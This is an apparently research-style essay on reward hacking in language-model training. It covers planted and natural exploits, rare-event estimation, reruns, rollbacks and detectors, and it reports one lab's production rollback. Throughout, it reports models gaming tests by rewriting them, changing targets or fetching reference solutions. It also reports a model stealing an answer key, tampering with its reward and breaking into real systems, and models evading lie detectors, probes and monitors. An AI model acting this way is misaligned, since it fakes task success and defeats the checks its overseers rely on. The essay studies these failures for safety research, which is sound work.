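*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) showed that planting a reward hack can take few examples. In its task, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. It receives two files, one for its solution and one with the test, and must return both. It can therefore pass by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the test, or by changing the target to a number it can reach. The proxy reward depends on whether the returned test passes, and the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle.

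The researchers first ran reinforcement learning on eight models without planting any examples of hacking, and two of them learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including roughly 187 hacks (about 1.2 percent) that o4-mini wrote without being asked to cheat.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked, but during reinforcement learning, hacking peaked at 80 to 90 percent of answers for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Two smaller models stayed below 20 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the researchers removed the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, hacking stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the example hacks mattered, but the paper doesn't describe repeating the runs with different seeds, so some of the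 models that look resistant might have hacked in another run.

A second experiment varied the share of hacks in a set of 2,000 examples. With 5 percent hacks, or 100 examples, Llama 3.2 3B ended up hacking about 80 percent of the time. The same model had stayed below 20 percent after seeing about 187 hacks among more than 15,000 honest solutions. The share of hacks seems to matter more than their number, at least for models this small.

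Fine-tuning also teaches things besides the exploit. Qwen2.5-3B hacked in about 60 percent of its answers after reinforcement learning alone. When it was fine-tuned on data containing 5 percent hacks before reinforcement learning, its hack rate leveled off at about 19 percent. The other 95 percent of the examples were honest solutions, which probably made the model better at the puzzle, so it had less to gain from cheating. A run in which fine-tuning planted the exploit can therefore underestimate the harm as well as overestimate it.

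### Planting with documents

A model can also pick up a tendency to hack from text that contains no examples of hacking. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright et al., 2025) describes experiments at Anthropic with two sets of invented documents. One set described a Claude that always hacks its reward when it can, and the other a Claude that never does. Both sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should come from the documents' claims and not their vocabulary.

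The table shows how often two models hacked on tasks with a tempting shortcut.

| Model | No documents | Documents about a Claude that hacks | Documents about a Claude that never hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The documents also affected a much rarer behavior. After a brief round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answers, Haiku tried to overwrite the tests for Python problems 0.02 percent of the time without documents and 0.09 percent with the pro-hacking set. This difference is small in a finished model but could matter at the start of a hackable run, where it would bring t50 forward by about 20 steps under constant selection at a strength of 0.07 per step.

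More realistic training afterwards brought the overwriting back to about zero, but the documents could still have an effect later. In a small experiment, Hu and colleagues gave models ordinary supervised training, after which they reasoned little about reward, and then used a grader that accepted both honest and hacked answers. All the models hacked more, but those trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward substantially more often. The researchers call the work preliminary. They used 92 to 150 million tokens of text, all placed at the end of pretraining, so a few scattered articles could have a far smaller effect.

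### How the model came to know the exploit

In Yudelson and Ivanov's runs, by comparison, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 both learned to hack reliably without planting. The hacking carried over to some new environments, including a chess task where the model can cheat against the engine. But on six tests of sabotage, cooperation with malicious actors and similar behavior, scores stayed around zero, except on a monitoring test that Kimi sometimes failed, as it sometimes had before training.

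The researchers tried to produce wider misbehavior by adding a prompt that called reward hacking unsafe and unacceptable. Hacking dropped briefly and then returned, but results on the other tests hardly changed.

Results from planted models look worse. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on coding problems with incorrect tests that no honest solution could pass, and a system prompt hinted at the available hacks. In some runs, the model had also been trained on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The researchers hoped this would stop hacking from leading to other misbehavior.

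The documents made hacking start sooner and in more runs, and the hacking models also behaved worse. On a combined misbehavior score from 0 to 1, the runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the runs with only the hints ended between 0.25 and 0.36. Complete separation between groups of four and five runs has a p-value of 1/126, or 0.008. The documents had already caused some misbehavior on one test before reinforcement learning, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers left that test out.

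All runs in both groups had learned to hack, so this experiment directly compares P(harm given discovery), which depended on how the model had learned about hacking.

| Experiment | How the model learned of the exploit | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues, reinforcement learning only | Found it during training | 2 of 8 models hacked |
| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning | Examples making up 1.2% of the data | 2 of the other 6 models hacked in most answers |
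| Hu and colleagues | Documents about hacking, with no examples | Hack rates rose by 3 to 4 points before any hackable training |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents describing the particular hacks | All 4 Olmo runs hacked and no GPT-OSS run did |
| Jose and Stastny, prompt only | Hints in the system prompt | Misbehavior scores of 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Jose and Stastny, prompt and documents | Hints, plus documents approving of hacking | Misbehavior scores of 0.37 to 0.55 |
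| Yudelson and Ivanov | Found it during training, helped by a curriculum | Both models hacked, with almost no wider misbehavior |

The rows differ in much more than planting, so we can't conclude from them that planting causes the wider misbehavior. Yudelson and Ivanov consider whether their models were simply resistant to it, but reject this as the main explanation because both models became broadly misaligned after supervised training on narrow examples of bad behavior. Their tasks also required many different hacks, so the models may have learned a set of tricks instead of a single identity as a cheater. They also note that Anthropic saw wider misbehavior in runs that used a prompt and no documents, so documents can't be necessary.

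Tests of misbehavior can also miss a change in what the model is trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) studied two reward-hacking models that Redwood Research had trained from GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5, which may be the same models discussed earlier. The hacking training had made both models' behavior depend more on what they believed about their grader.

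### Testing whether planted and natural exploits behave alike

Planted runs can stand in for natural ones only if the exploit behaves the same way in both, but it might take a different form in each. In *Countdown-Code*, the planted Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, as some of o4-mini's examples did. Qwen2.5-3B, which found its hack during reinforcement learning, always changed the target number instead. A detector built from the planted run to monitor the test file would have missed that hack. The two models also differ in size, so a better comparison would use Qwen2.5-3B for both runs, since it can hack with or without planting.

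Planted exploits also start out more common. Lyu and colleagues estimate that, at its natural rate, their model would have produced fewer than 0.03 rewarded hacks per step, or fewer than nine over 300 steps, even if the judge accepted every attempt. In the planted runs, a pattern had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. One of these patterns could easily appear in a natural run without spreading, as happened in three runs without planting, whereas exploitation began in all three matching planted runs.

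A team can check how much the starting rate matters by planting patterns at several rates. In Lyu and colleagues' core runs, none of the 112 patterns planted in 0.3 percent of the fine-tuning examples took hold, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2 percent and 7 of 112 at 4 percent. But each run contained patterns at all three rates, so the more common ones may have kept the rarer ones from taking hold. Planting one pattern per run would show whether a rare pattern can take hold when no others are present. The researchers acknowledge that their planting doesn't model spontaneous emergence.

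A planted exploit is also available from the first step, while a natural one may appear late. Suppose a run lasts 200 steps, discovery is equally likely at each step, and the exploit needs another 80 steps to cause harm. Every run with a planted exploit would end in harm, but only 60 percent of natural discoveries would come early enough to cause it. To correct for this, a team could introduce the exploit at different steps and weight the results by how often natural discovery happens at each.

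The best test of planting would use an exploit that ordinary runs discover fairly often, perhaps in one run out of five, so that a team can collect enough natural cases. It would train planted and unplanted runs of the same model, plus a control group fine-tuned on the same data without the exploit. It would then compare the runs that hack, at equal hack rates, on the form of the exploit, how fast its log-odds grow, and how the model behaves on other tasks. If the planted and unplanted runs were similar, planting would be more believable for rarer exploits, although those could still behave differently.

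A small study can detect a large difference between planted and natural runs, but it can't establish that there is no difference. Even if all five runs in each group ended in harm, the exact confidence interval for each group's rate of harm would be 48 to 100 percent.

### Making discovery more likely

Instead of supplying the exploit, a team can give the model more chances to find it. The natural way is to sample more rollouts. If a share D of runs discover the exploit with k times the usual number of rollouts, and every rollout has the same independent chance of containing it, the share of ordinary runs that would discover it is

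d = 1 − (1 − D)^(1/k)

For example, if 60 percent of runs find the exploit with 16 times as many rollouts, about 5.6 percent would find it with the usual number.

This conversion fails if training on the extra rollouts changes what the model learns. Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over sooner with more rollouts per prompt. A team can avoid the problem by searching extra rollouts for exploits at each step but leaving them out of the update, so that training proceeds as it otherwise would. The extra rollouts then show how close the run came to discovering a hack, but not what the model would have done after discovering one. To estimate the harm, the team would still need to train on some of the exploits.

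Harder tasks can make reward hacking more common in two ways. GRPO reinforces a hack more strongly when the other attempts in its group fail, as in the LeetCode runs, and models may also attempt more hacks when they have trouble solving a task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games with planted loopholes, at five levels of difficulty. In most combinations of model and game, the hack rate rose steadily as the game got harder. Each combination had only ten games per level. The models also weren't being trained, so the study measured how often they attempt hacks, not whether training would reinforce those hacks.

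If researchers change the tasks or encourage exploration to make hacks more common, they have no simple formula for estimating how often hacks would occur under the original training recipe. Yudelson and Ivanov chose a curriculum that helped their models find hacks, which suited their purpose of studying the consequences, but their runs don't show how often a model would find those hacks under an ordinary curriculum.

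### Splitting a rare outcome into stages

Multilevel splitting is a way to make rare outcomes common without changing the recipe. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) traces the method to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951. It replaces one rare event with a series of more common ones. If reaching a final level requires passing two earlier levels, then

P(final level) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × P(final level given level 2)

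An outcome with a probability of 1 in 1,000 could consist of three stages that each have a probability of 1 in 10.

In training, the rare outcome might be a hack rate of 50 percent within 200 steps, with earlier levels at 2 and 10 percent. A team could start 100 ordinary runs and save a full checkpoint of each run when it first reaches 2 percent. It would then start 100 copies, each from a randomly chosen checkpoint, with new randomness from that point on. It would save a checkpoint of each copy that reaches 10 percent, when it first does so, and repeat the procedure from those checkpoints. The table shows invented results.

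| Stage | Runs or copies started | Reached the next level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to 2 percent | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 2 to 10 percent | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 10 to 50 percent | 100 | 11 | 11% |

The estimated probability of the rare outcome is 0.12 × 0.09 × 0.11, or about 1.2 in 1,000. The team also has 11 runs that ended in that outcome, and in each the model found the exploit by itself. With 300 ordinary runs, the team would have had about a 30 percent chance of seeing at least one such run.

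If the three stages were independent and each had a true probability of 1 in 10, the estimate would typically be off by about half its value. Ordinary repetition would need about 3,400 runs to be as accurate. The copies also take less compute than full runs, because they skip the steps their parent has already completed.

*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes this kind of splitting, which copies simulated paths when they reach a given level. Training a model has much the same structure, but four conditions have to hold for splitting to work.

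The levels must lie on the way to the outcome, and runs must reach them more often than they reach the outcome itself. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes such states as gateways. This condition is the hardest to meet for reward hacking. If an exploit has a one-in-a-million chance per rollout, the measured hack rate is zero until the model happens to sample it, so the team can't use the hack rate to set levels before then. The team would need a score that changes earlier. One candidate is the probability that the model assigns to a known exploit written out in full, which the team can calculate without sampling the exploit. This works only for an exploit the team has already thought of, and it misses other ways of writing the same one.

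A checkpoint used to fork a run must restore more than the model's weights. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (2007) assumes for simplicity that the future depends only on the current state. A checkpoint without the optimizer state or the position in the learning-rate schedule would break that assumption.

The copies must also diverge. *GANISP* (2021) points out that copies of a random system diverge on their own, while copies of a deterministic one need a small disturbance. Reproducible training is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so each copy needs a new seed. Even then, copies of one parent may end up alike because the parent's history has mostly determined the outcome. In the invented forking example, 82 percent of the variation was fixed by step 100, so ten copies made from one parent at that point would give about as much information as 1.2 independent runs.

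Finally, the number of copies has to match the success rate at each stage. If there are too few, every branch may die out before the final stage, while too many make the required compute grow exponentially. Ten copies per success is about right when one in ten succeeds, but a team would need a pilot experiment to estimate that rate.

No published study appears to have used splitting to estimate the probability of a training outcome. The 2018 robustness paper used it to find rare inputs that make an image classifier fail. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the internal activations of small language models, and they believe they were the first to do so. Both studies kept the model fixed, and drawing a new sample took a tiny fraction of the compute needed for a training run. Researchers have already forked training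 runs to study when the runs diverge, so the missing step is to choose which checkpoints to fork by how close they are to the rare outcome.

### Extrapolating from common events to rare ones

Extrapolation needs no rare event at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, wanted to know whether a model that behaves well on a thousand test queries will misbehave somewhere among a hundred thousand. Each query has an elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. A query can have a p of one in 1,000 without ever producing a bad answer in testing. Jones and colleagues measured p for each test query, often by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer, and then converted it into a score:

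ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If Q(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then for large n

Q(n) = (log n + b) / a

where a and b are constants. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. In terms of p, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor.

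Suppose one test query in 100 has a p above 0.01 percent and one in 1,000 has a p above 0.1 percent. The natural logarithms of these thresholds are −9.21 and −6.91, so −log p shrinks by a quarter when queries are ten times rarer. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold step, one query in 10,000 will have a p above 0.56 percent, and one in 100,000 a p above 2.1 percent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, among other things. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest p among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the tail method. They made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries, and assumed the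 new queries came from the same source as the old ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes similar forecasts, but its test held out 70 percent of 7,725 queries, so it extrapolated to a set only about twice as large as the one it used to make the forecasts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied even rarer events. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the top choice of a transformer with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They had measured these probabilities using about 4.3 billion samples per case, but each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

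Some methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce a rare token. Another extrapolated from activations by splitting each sampled activation into two uncorrelated parts and combining every first part with every second part, so n samples gave n² artificial activations. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, but unlike the activation method, it has to find at least one input that produces the token.

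The combinations are valid only if the two parts are independent, and parts can be uncorrelated without being independent. Parulekar and Liu found that this method tends to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. Their splitting method had less bias and did better in the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate, which a safety team might prefer.

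All of these methods apply to one finished model. A team can send that model a million queries and measure a probability for each one, but a training run gives only one outcome, and getting another requires another run. With ten runs, the ten highest scores are all the scores, so there is no tail to fit.

More runs wouldn't necessarily help, because the rare outcome may not lie on the same curve as the common ones. Suppose 99 percent of runs never discover an exploit and end with hack rates below 1 percent, while the rest discover it and end near 95 percent. If a team trains 50 runs, there is about a 60 percent chance that none of them discovers the exploit. A curve fitted to those 50 hack rates would be based on data without the jump, so it might put the worst of 1,000 runs at 2 or 3 percent, when about ten of them would be near 95 percent.

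Tail methods can still help with P(discovery). If a team measures an exploit's probability on 1,000 prompts but will train on 100,000, it can use the tail to estimate how likely the exploit is on the most vulnerable prompts it hasn't tested. Jones and colleagues combine such probabilities over n queries as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the discovery formula with a different probability for each rollout. The result is the chance that the starting model would sample the exploit at least once in that many attempts. During training the probabilities change, so a team would have to repeat the measurement at later checkpoints, and those checkpoints would describe only the runs they came from.

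## Does it help to discard a bad run and train again?

If chance decides whether a run hacks, a developer can discard a run that hacked and train again. Developers do reject finished models. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Whether a second run is any safer depends on how often the training recipe produces hacking and how reliably the developer's check detects it.

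### The chance that a passing run is bad

Let q be the per-run probability of hacking, which a team has to estimate from repeated runs. Let d be the detection rate, the share of hacking runs that fail the check, and f the false-alarm rate, the share of clean runs that fail it. A hacking run passes with probability 1 − d and a clean run with probability 1 − f, so by Bayes' rule

P(bad given pass) = q(1 − d) / [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

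Suppose 30 percent of runs hack (q), the check catches 80 percent of those (d), and it wrongly flags 5 percent of clean runs (f). Of 1,000 runs, 300 hack and 60 of those pass. The other 700 are clean and 665 of them pass. So 60 of the 725 passing runs hack, or about 8 percent, compared with 30 percent without the check. Since 72.5 percent of runs pass, the team needs an average of 1/0.725, or about 1.4, runs to get one that passes.

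The table keeps the same check and changes only the recipe.

| Per-run probability of hacking | Passing runs that are bad | Average runs until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 60% | 24% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 65% | 3.6 |
| 99% | 95% | 4.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 5.0 |

In the last rows, the team keeps training new runs until the check misses the hacking in one of them. Even a recipe that always leads to hacking produces a passing model after five runs on average. That model's result looks the same as a clean model's, so the only warning is the number of runs that failed before it.

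Those failures matter because a team rarely knows q. Suppose it thinks q is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. If the first run passes, it has a 17 percent chance of being bad. If two runs fail and the third passes, the third has a 60 percent chance of being bad, because the two failures are strong evidence that q is 90 percent. A team that reports only the passing run leaves out the evidence that this run is probably bad.

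A stricter check is often worth the extra false alarms. If a lower threshold raised d to 95 percent and f to 30 percent, then with q at 30 percent, only 3 percent of passing runs would be bad, and the team would need two runs on average instead of 1.4. The extra training is worthwhile for a small model but much harder to accept when each run takes months.

### When the misses share a cause

A team usually measures the detection rate on hacks it already knows about. If the check catches 80 percent of those, but a quarter of hacking runs use an exploit it can't detect, the real detection rate is 60 percent. The share of passing runs that are bad is therefore 15 percent rather than 8. Repeating the same check doesn't help, because it will miss the same exploit every time.

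A second check helps only if it catches bad runs that the first one misses. If two independent checks each caught 80 percent of bad runs and wrongly flagged 5 percent of good ones, about 2 percent of the runs that passed both would be bad. If both checks missed exactly the same bad runs, the figure would stay at about 8 percent.

Some evidence suggests that misses overlap. When Wong and colleagues trained a model with penalties from one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43 percent on the three seeds they examined. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34 percent. With only three seeds, the error bars are wide (12 to 48 percent for the smallest drop), and stronger judges might have lost less accuracy. Still, a team that trains with one judge and checks the result with another shouldn't treat the second as independent.

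A whole class of tests can also miss the same misbehavior. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a large model on 80 production environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key and tampered with its own reward. But it appeared aligned in evaluations that had no clear grader and no way to earn a high reward by misbehaving. If a team checked its runs only with such evaluations, every run that ended this way could pass, however many the team trained.

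Anthropic's alignment assessment of four cybersecurity incidents describes a monitoring failure outside training. Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and the company says that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It then tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the three incidents it had studied in depth. They caught two but missed the one that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was a simulation. These incidents weren't reward hacks in training, so they don't provide a value for d, but they show that a monitor can catch less serious cases and miss the most serious one.

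### Selecting finished runs and training against a detector

A team with a detector could also put it in the reward and penalize whatever it flags. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that this applies a different pressure from discarding the runs that the detector flags.

In his example, 90 percent of a developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its designers didn't intend. A test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model with a randomly chosen idea, discards it if it fails the test, and repeats until one passes. This is the rerun calculation with q and d at 90 percent and f at 10 percent. Getting a model that passes takes 5.6 attempts on average, and half of the passing models are aligned.

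If the developer instead trains against the test, MacDermott assumes that every misaligned model that fails has weights very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. Training can then make a failing model pass with a small change that leaves it misaligned. Nearly every model passes, but only about 10 percent are aligned, the same as with no test. The 50 percent follows from Bayes' rule, but MacDermott describes the 10 percent as an intuition about where training would go.

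He compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate a sentence, whoever succeeds probably speaks French. But if you first put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, people will look up the translation.

Commenters mostly dispute the assumptions. One objects that the ideas on such a list won't succeed or fail independently, because many will work if alignment turns out to be easy and almost none will if it turns out to be hard. MacDermott agrees that selection matters only when some ideas work and others don't. He also concedes that it achieves little when few models are aligned and the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2 percent of the models that pass are aligned.

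A longer reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training against a test changes both the share of bad models and the test's ability to find them, so the choice depends on the net effect. In the earlier recipe, 8 percent of passing runs were bad. Suppose that penalizing flagged rollouts cut q from 30 to 5 percent but also lowered d from 80 to 20 percent. Only 4 percent of passing runs would then be bad, so training against the detector would be better than selection. If q fell only to 15 percent, with the same drop in d, 13 percent of passing runs would be bad and selection would be better.

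Experiments on training against a detector have found both outcomes. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post about monitors that read a model's chain of thought, summarizes work by the research group FAR on lie detectors. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, models trained with GRPO learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. When it caught more than about 80 percent, or when training strongly penalized drifting from the original model, they lied less than 25 percent of the time. MacDermott is therefore right about the danger of training against weak detectors, but his claim that training against a detector is "doomed" is too strong.

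The screening in the LeetCode experiments falls between the two methods, because it selects rollouts instead of runs. Wong and colleagues found that penalties from a probe made the model shift its internal activations so that the probe no longer fired, while screening with a probe did not. This supports MacDermott's distinction. But some screened runs still learned to hack, using answers that the probe had misjudged from the start. Selection among finished runs avoids this problem, because a hack that the check misses in one run can't affect the next run's training.

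That protection weakens if the developer learns from the failures. MacDermott notes that people usually choose what to try next based on validation scores, so the search can slowly overfit to the test. A team that adjusts its recipe after every failed check until one passes may have found a recipe that hides hacking well. The longer reply still argues that learning which ideas are bad is better than repeating runs blindly, and that no organization could discard many runs if each cost $10 billion. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests a compromise of training with some detectors and keeping others back for the final check.

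### New seed, rollback or new recipe

Restarting with a new seed changes the random parts of training, so it helps most when the first run discovered the exploit by bad luck. If only 5 percent of runs sample an exploit, a new run has a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. Nearly every run samples the LeetCode exploit within a few steps, so a new seed can change only whether and how fast it spreads. On the hard problems it spread in all ten runs, so another seed was unlikely to help.

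Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint saves compute but keeps everything the run had learned by that point. On the logistic curve for the LeetCode exploit, the hack rate at step 50 is 2.9 percent, which could easily make the checkpoint seem free of hacking but is already 32 times the starting rate. If training resumed from there with the same recipe, hacking would still become dominant at about step 100.

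In the invented forking example, where half of all runs hacked, the four parent runs had chances of 80, 60, 40 and 20 percent at step 50. A run that did hack probably came from one of the riskier parents. Weighting each parent by its own chance of hacking gives the chance that a second attempt from the same checkpoint also hacks:

(0.8² + 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.2²) / (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) = 60 percent

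The same calculation gives 91 percent from step 100 and 50 percent from a new seed. Suppose each run lasts 200 steps and the team can recognize a clean one perfectly. Getting a clean run takes 400 steps on average if the team starts over each time, and about 480 if it returns to the step-50 checkpoint, even though each attempt from there is a quarter shorter. The step-100 checkpoint has a 50 percent chance of belonging to the parent that always hacks, in which case no number of attempts would produce a clean run.

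A team therefore has to work out when amplification began and roll back to a checkpoint from before then. The language-model agent in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* succeeded in dating the onset of hacking when it found two checkpoints between which the shortcut became common and then narrowed the gap. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints showed that hacking had occurred but not when. Even an accurately dated onset is too late a point to roll back to, because the exploit was already spreading before it crossed the threshold that defines onset.

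Of the three responses, only changing the recipe changes q. Moving from the hard LeetCode problems to the easier ones cut the share of hacking runs from ten in ten to six in ten. With a check that catches 80 percent of hacking runs and wrongly fails 5 percent of clean ones, this would lower the share of passing runs that are bad from 100 to 24 percent. The 24 percent is very uncertain, because the exact interval for six hacks in ten runs gives a range of about 7 to 60 percent. Prompt order can also matter more than the seed. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose prompt orders that delayed the onset of hacking by much more than the usual difference in onset between repeats of one recipe.

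The most direct change is to remove the flaw. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes software agents that were supposed to repair code but fetched the reference solution instead. They found it in the Git history, downloaded it from GitHub with command-line tools, got it through Python's package installer, or wrote Python code to download it. The developers disabled Git, hid its directory, and blocked all network access except to approved services. If they had blocked only Git, the other three routes would have stayed open, and a new run could have learned one of them.

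*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines these responses. It advises teams that find a hack to return to the last clean checkpoint, double the KL penalty, and add the exploit to the examples that teach the reward model what to reject. The rollback removes the hack the model has learned, and the other two steps make the model less likely to learn it again.

### What Anthropic did during a production run

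Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) reports that in February the company rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the environments to keep it from learning them again.

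A new seed alone would probably have been a poor choice here. Anthropic traces the notes to environments whose prompts did include a reviewer, so training again on the same environments would have encouraged them again. But the company made both changes together in a single run, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed, or whether the habits would have returned after a rollback alone.

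Finding the problem within days also made the rollback practical. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic didn't detect the tendency to hack until late in training, when going back far enough would have meant discarding much more of the run.

By spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after fixing them. This was a large-scale recipe change aimed at all later runs rather than a single bad run.

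Anthropic also found that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The same mistake would weaken a check on finished runs. If a monitor flags 80 percent of hacking runs and reviewers wrongly clear one in ten of the hacking runs it flags, the detection rate falls to 72 percent. In the original example, bad runs would rise from 8 to about 11 percent of those that pass, even if the reviewers also cleared every false alarm.
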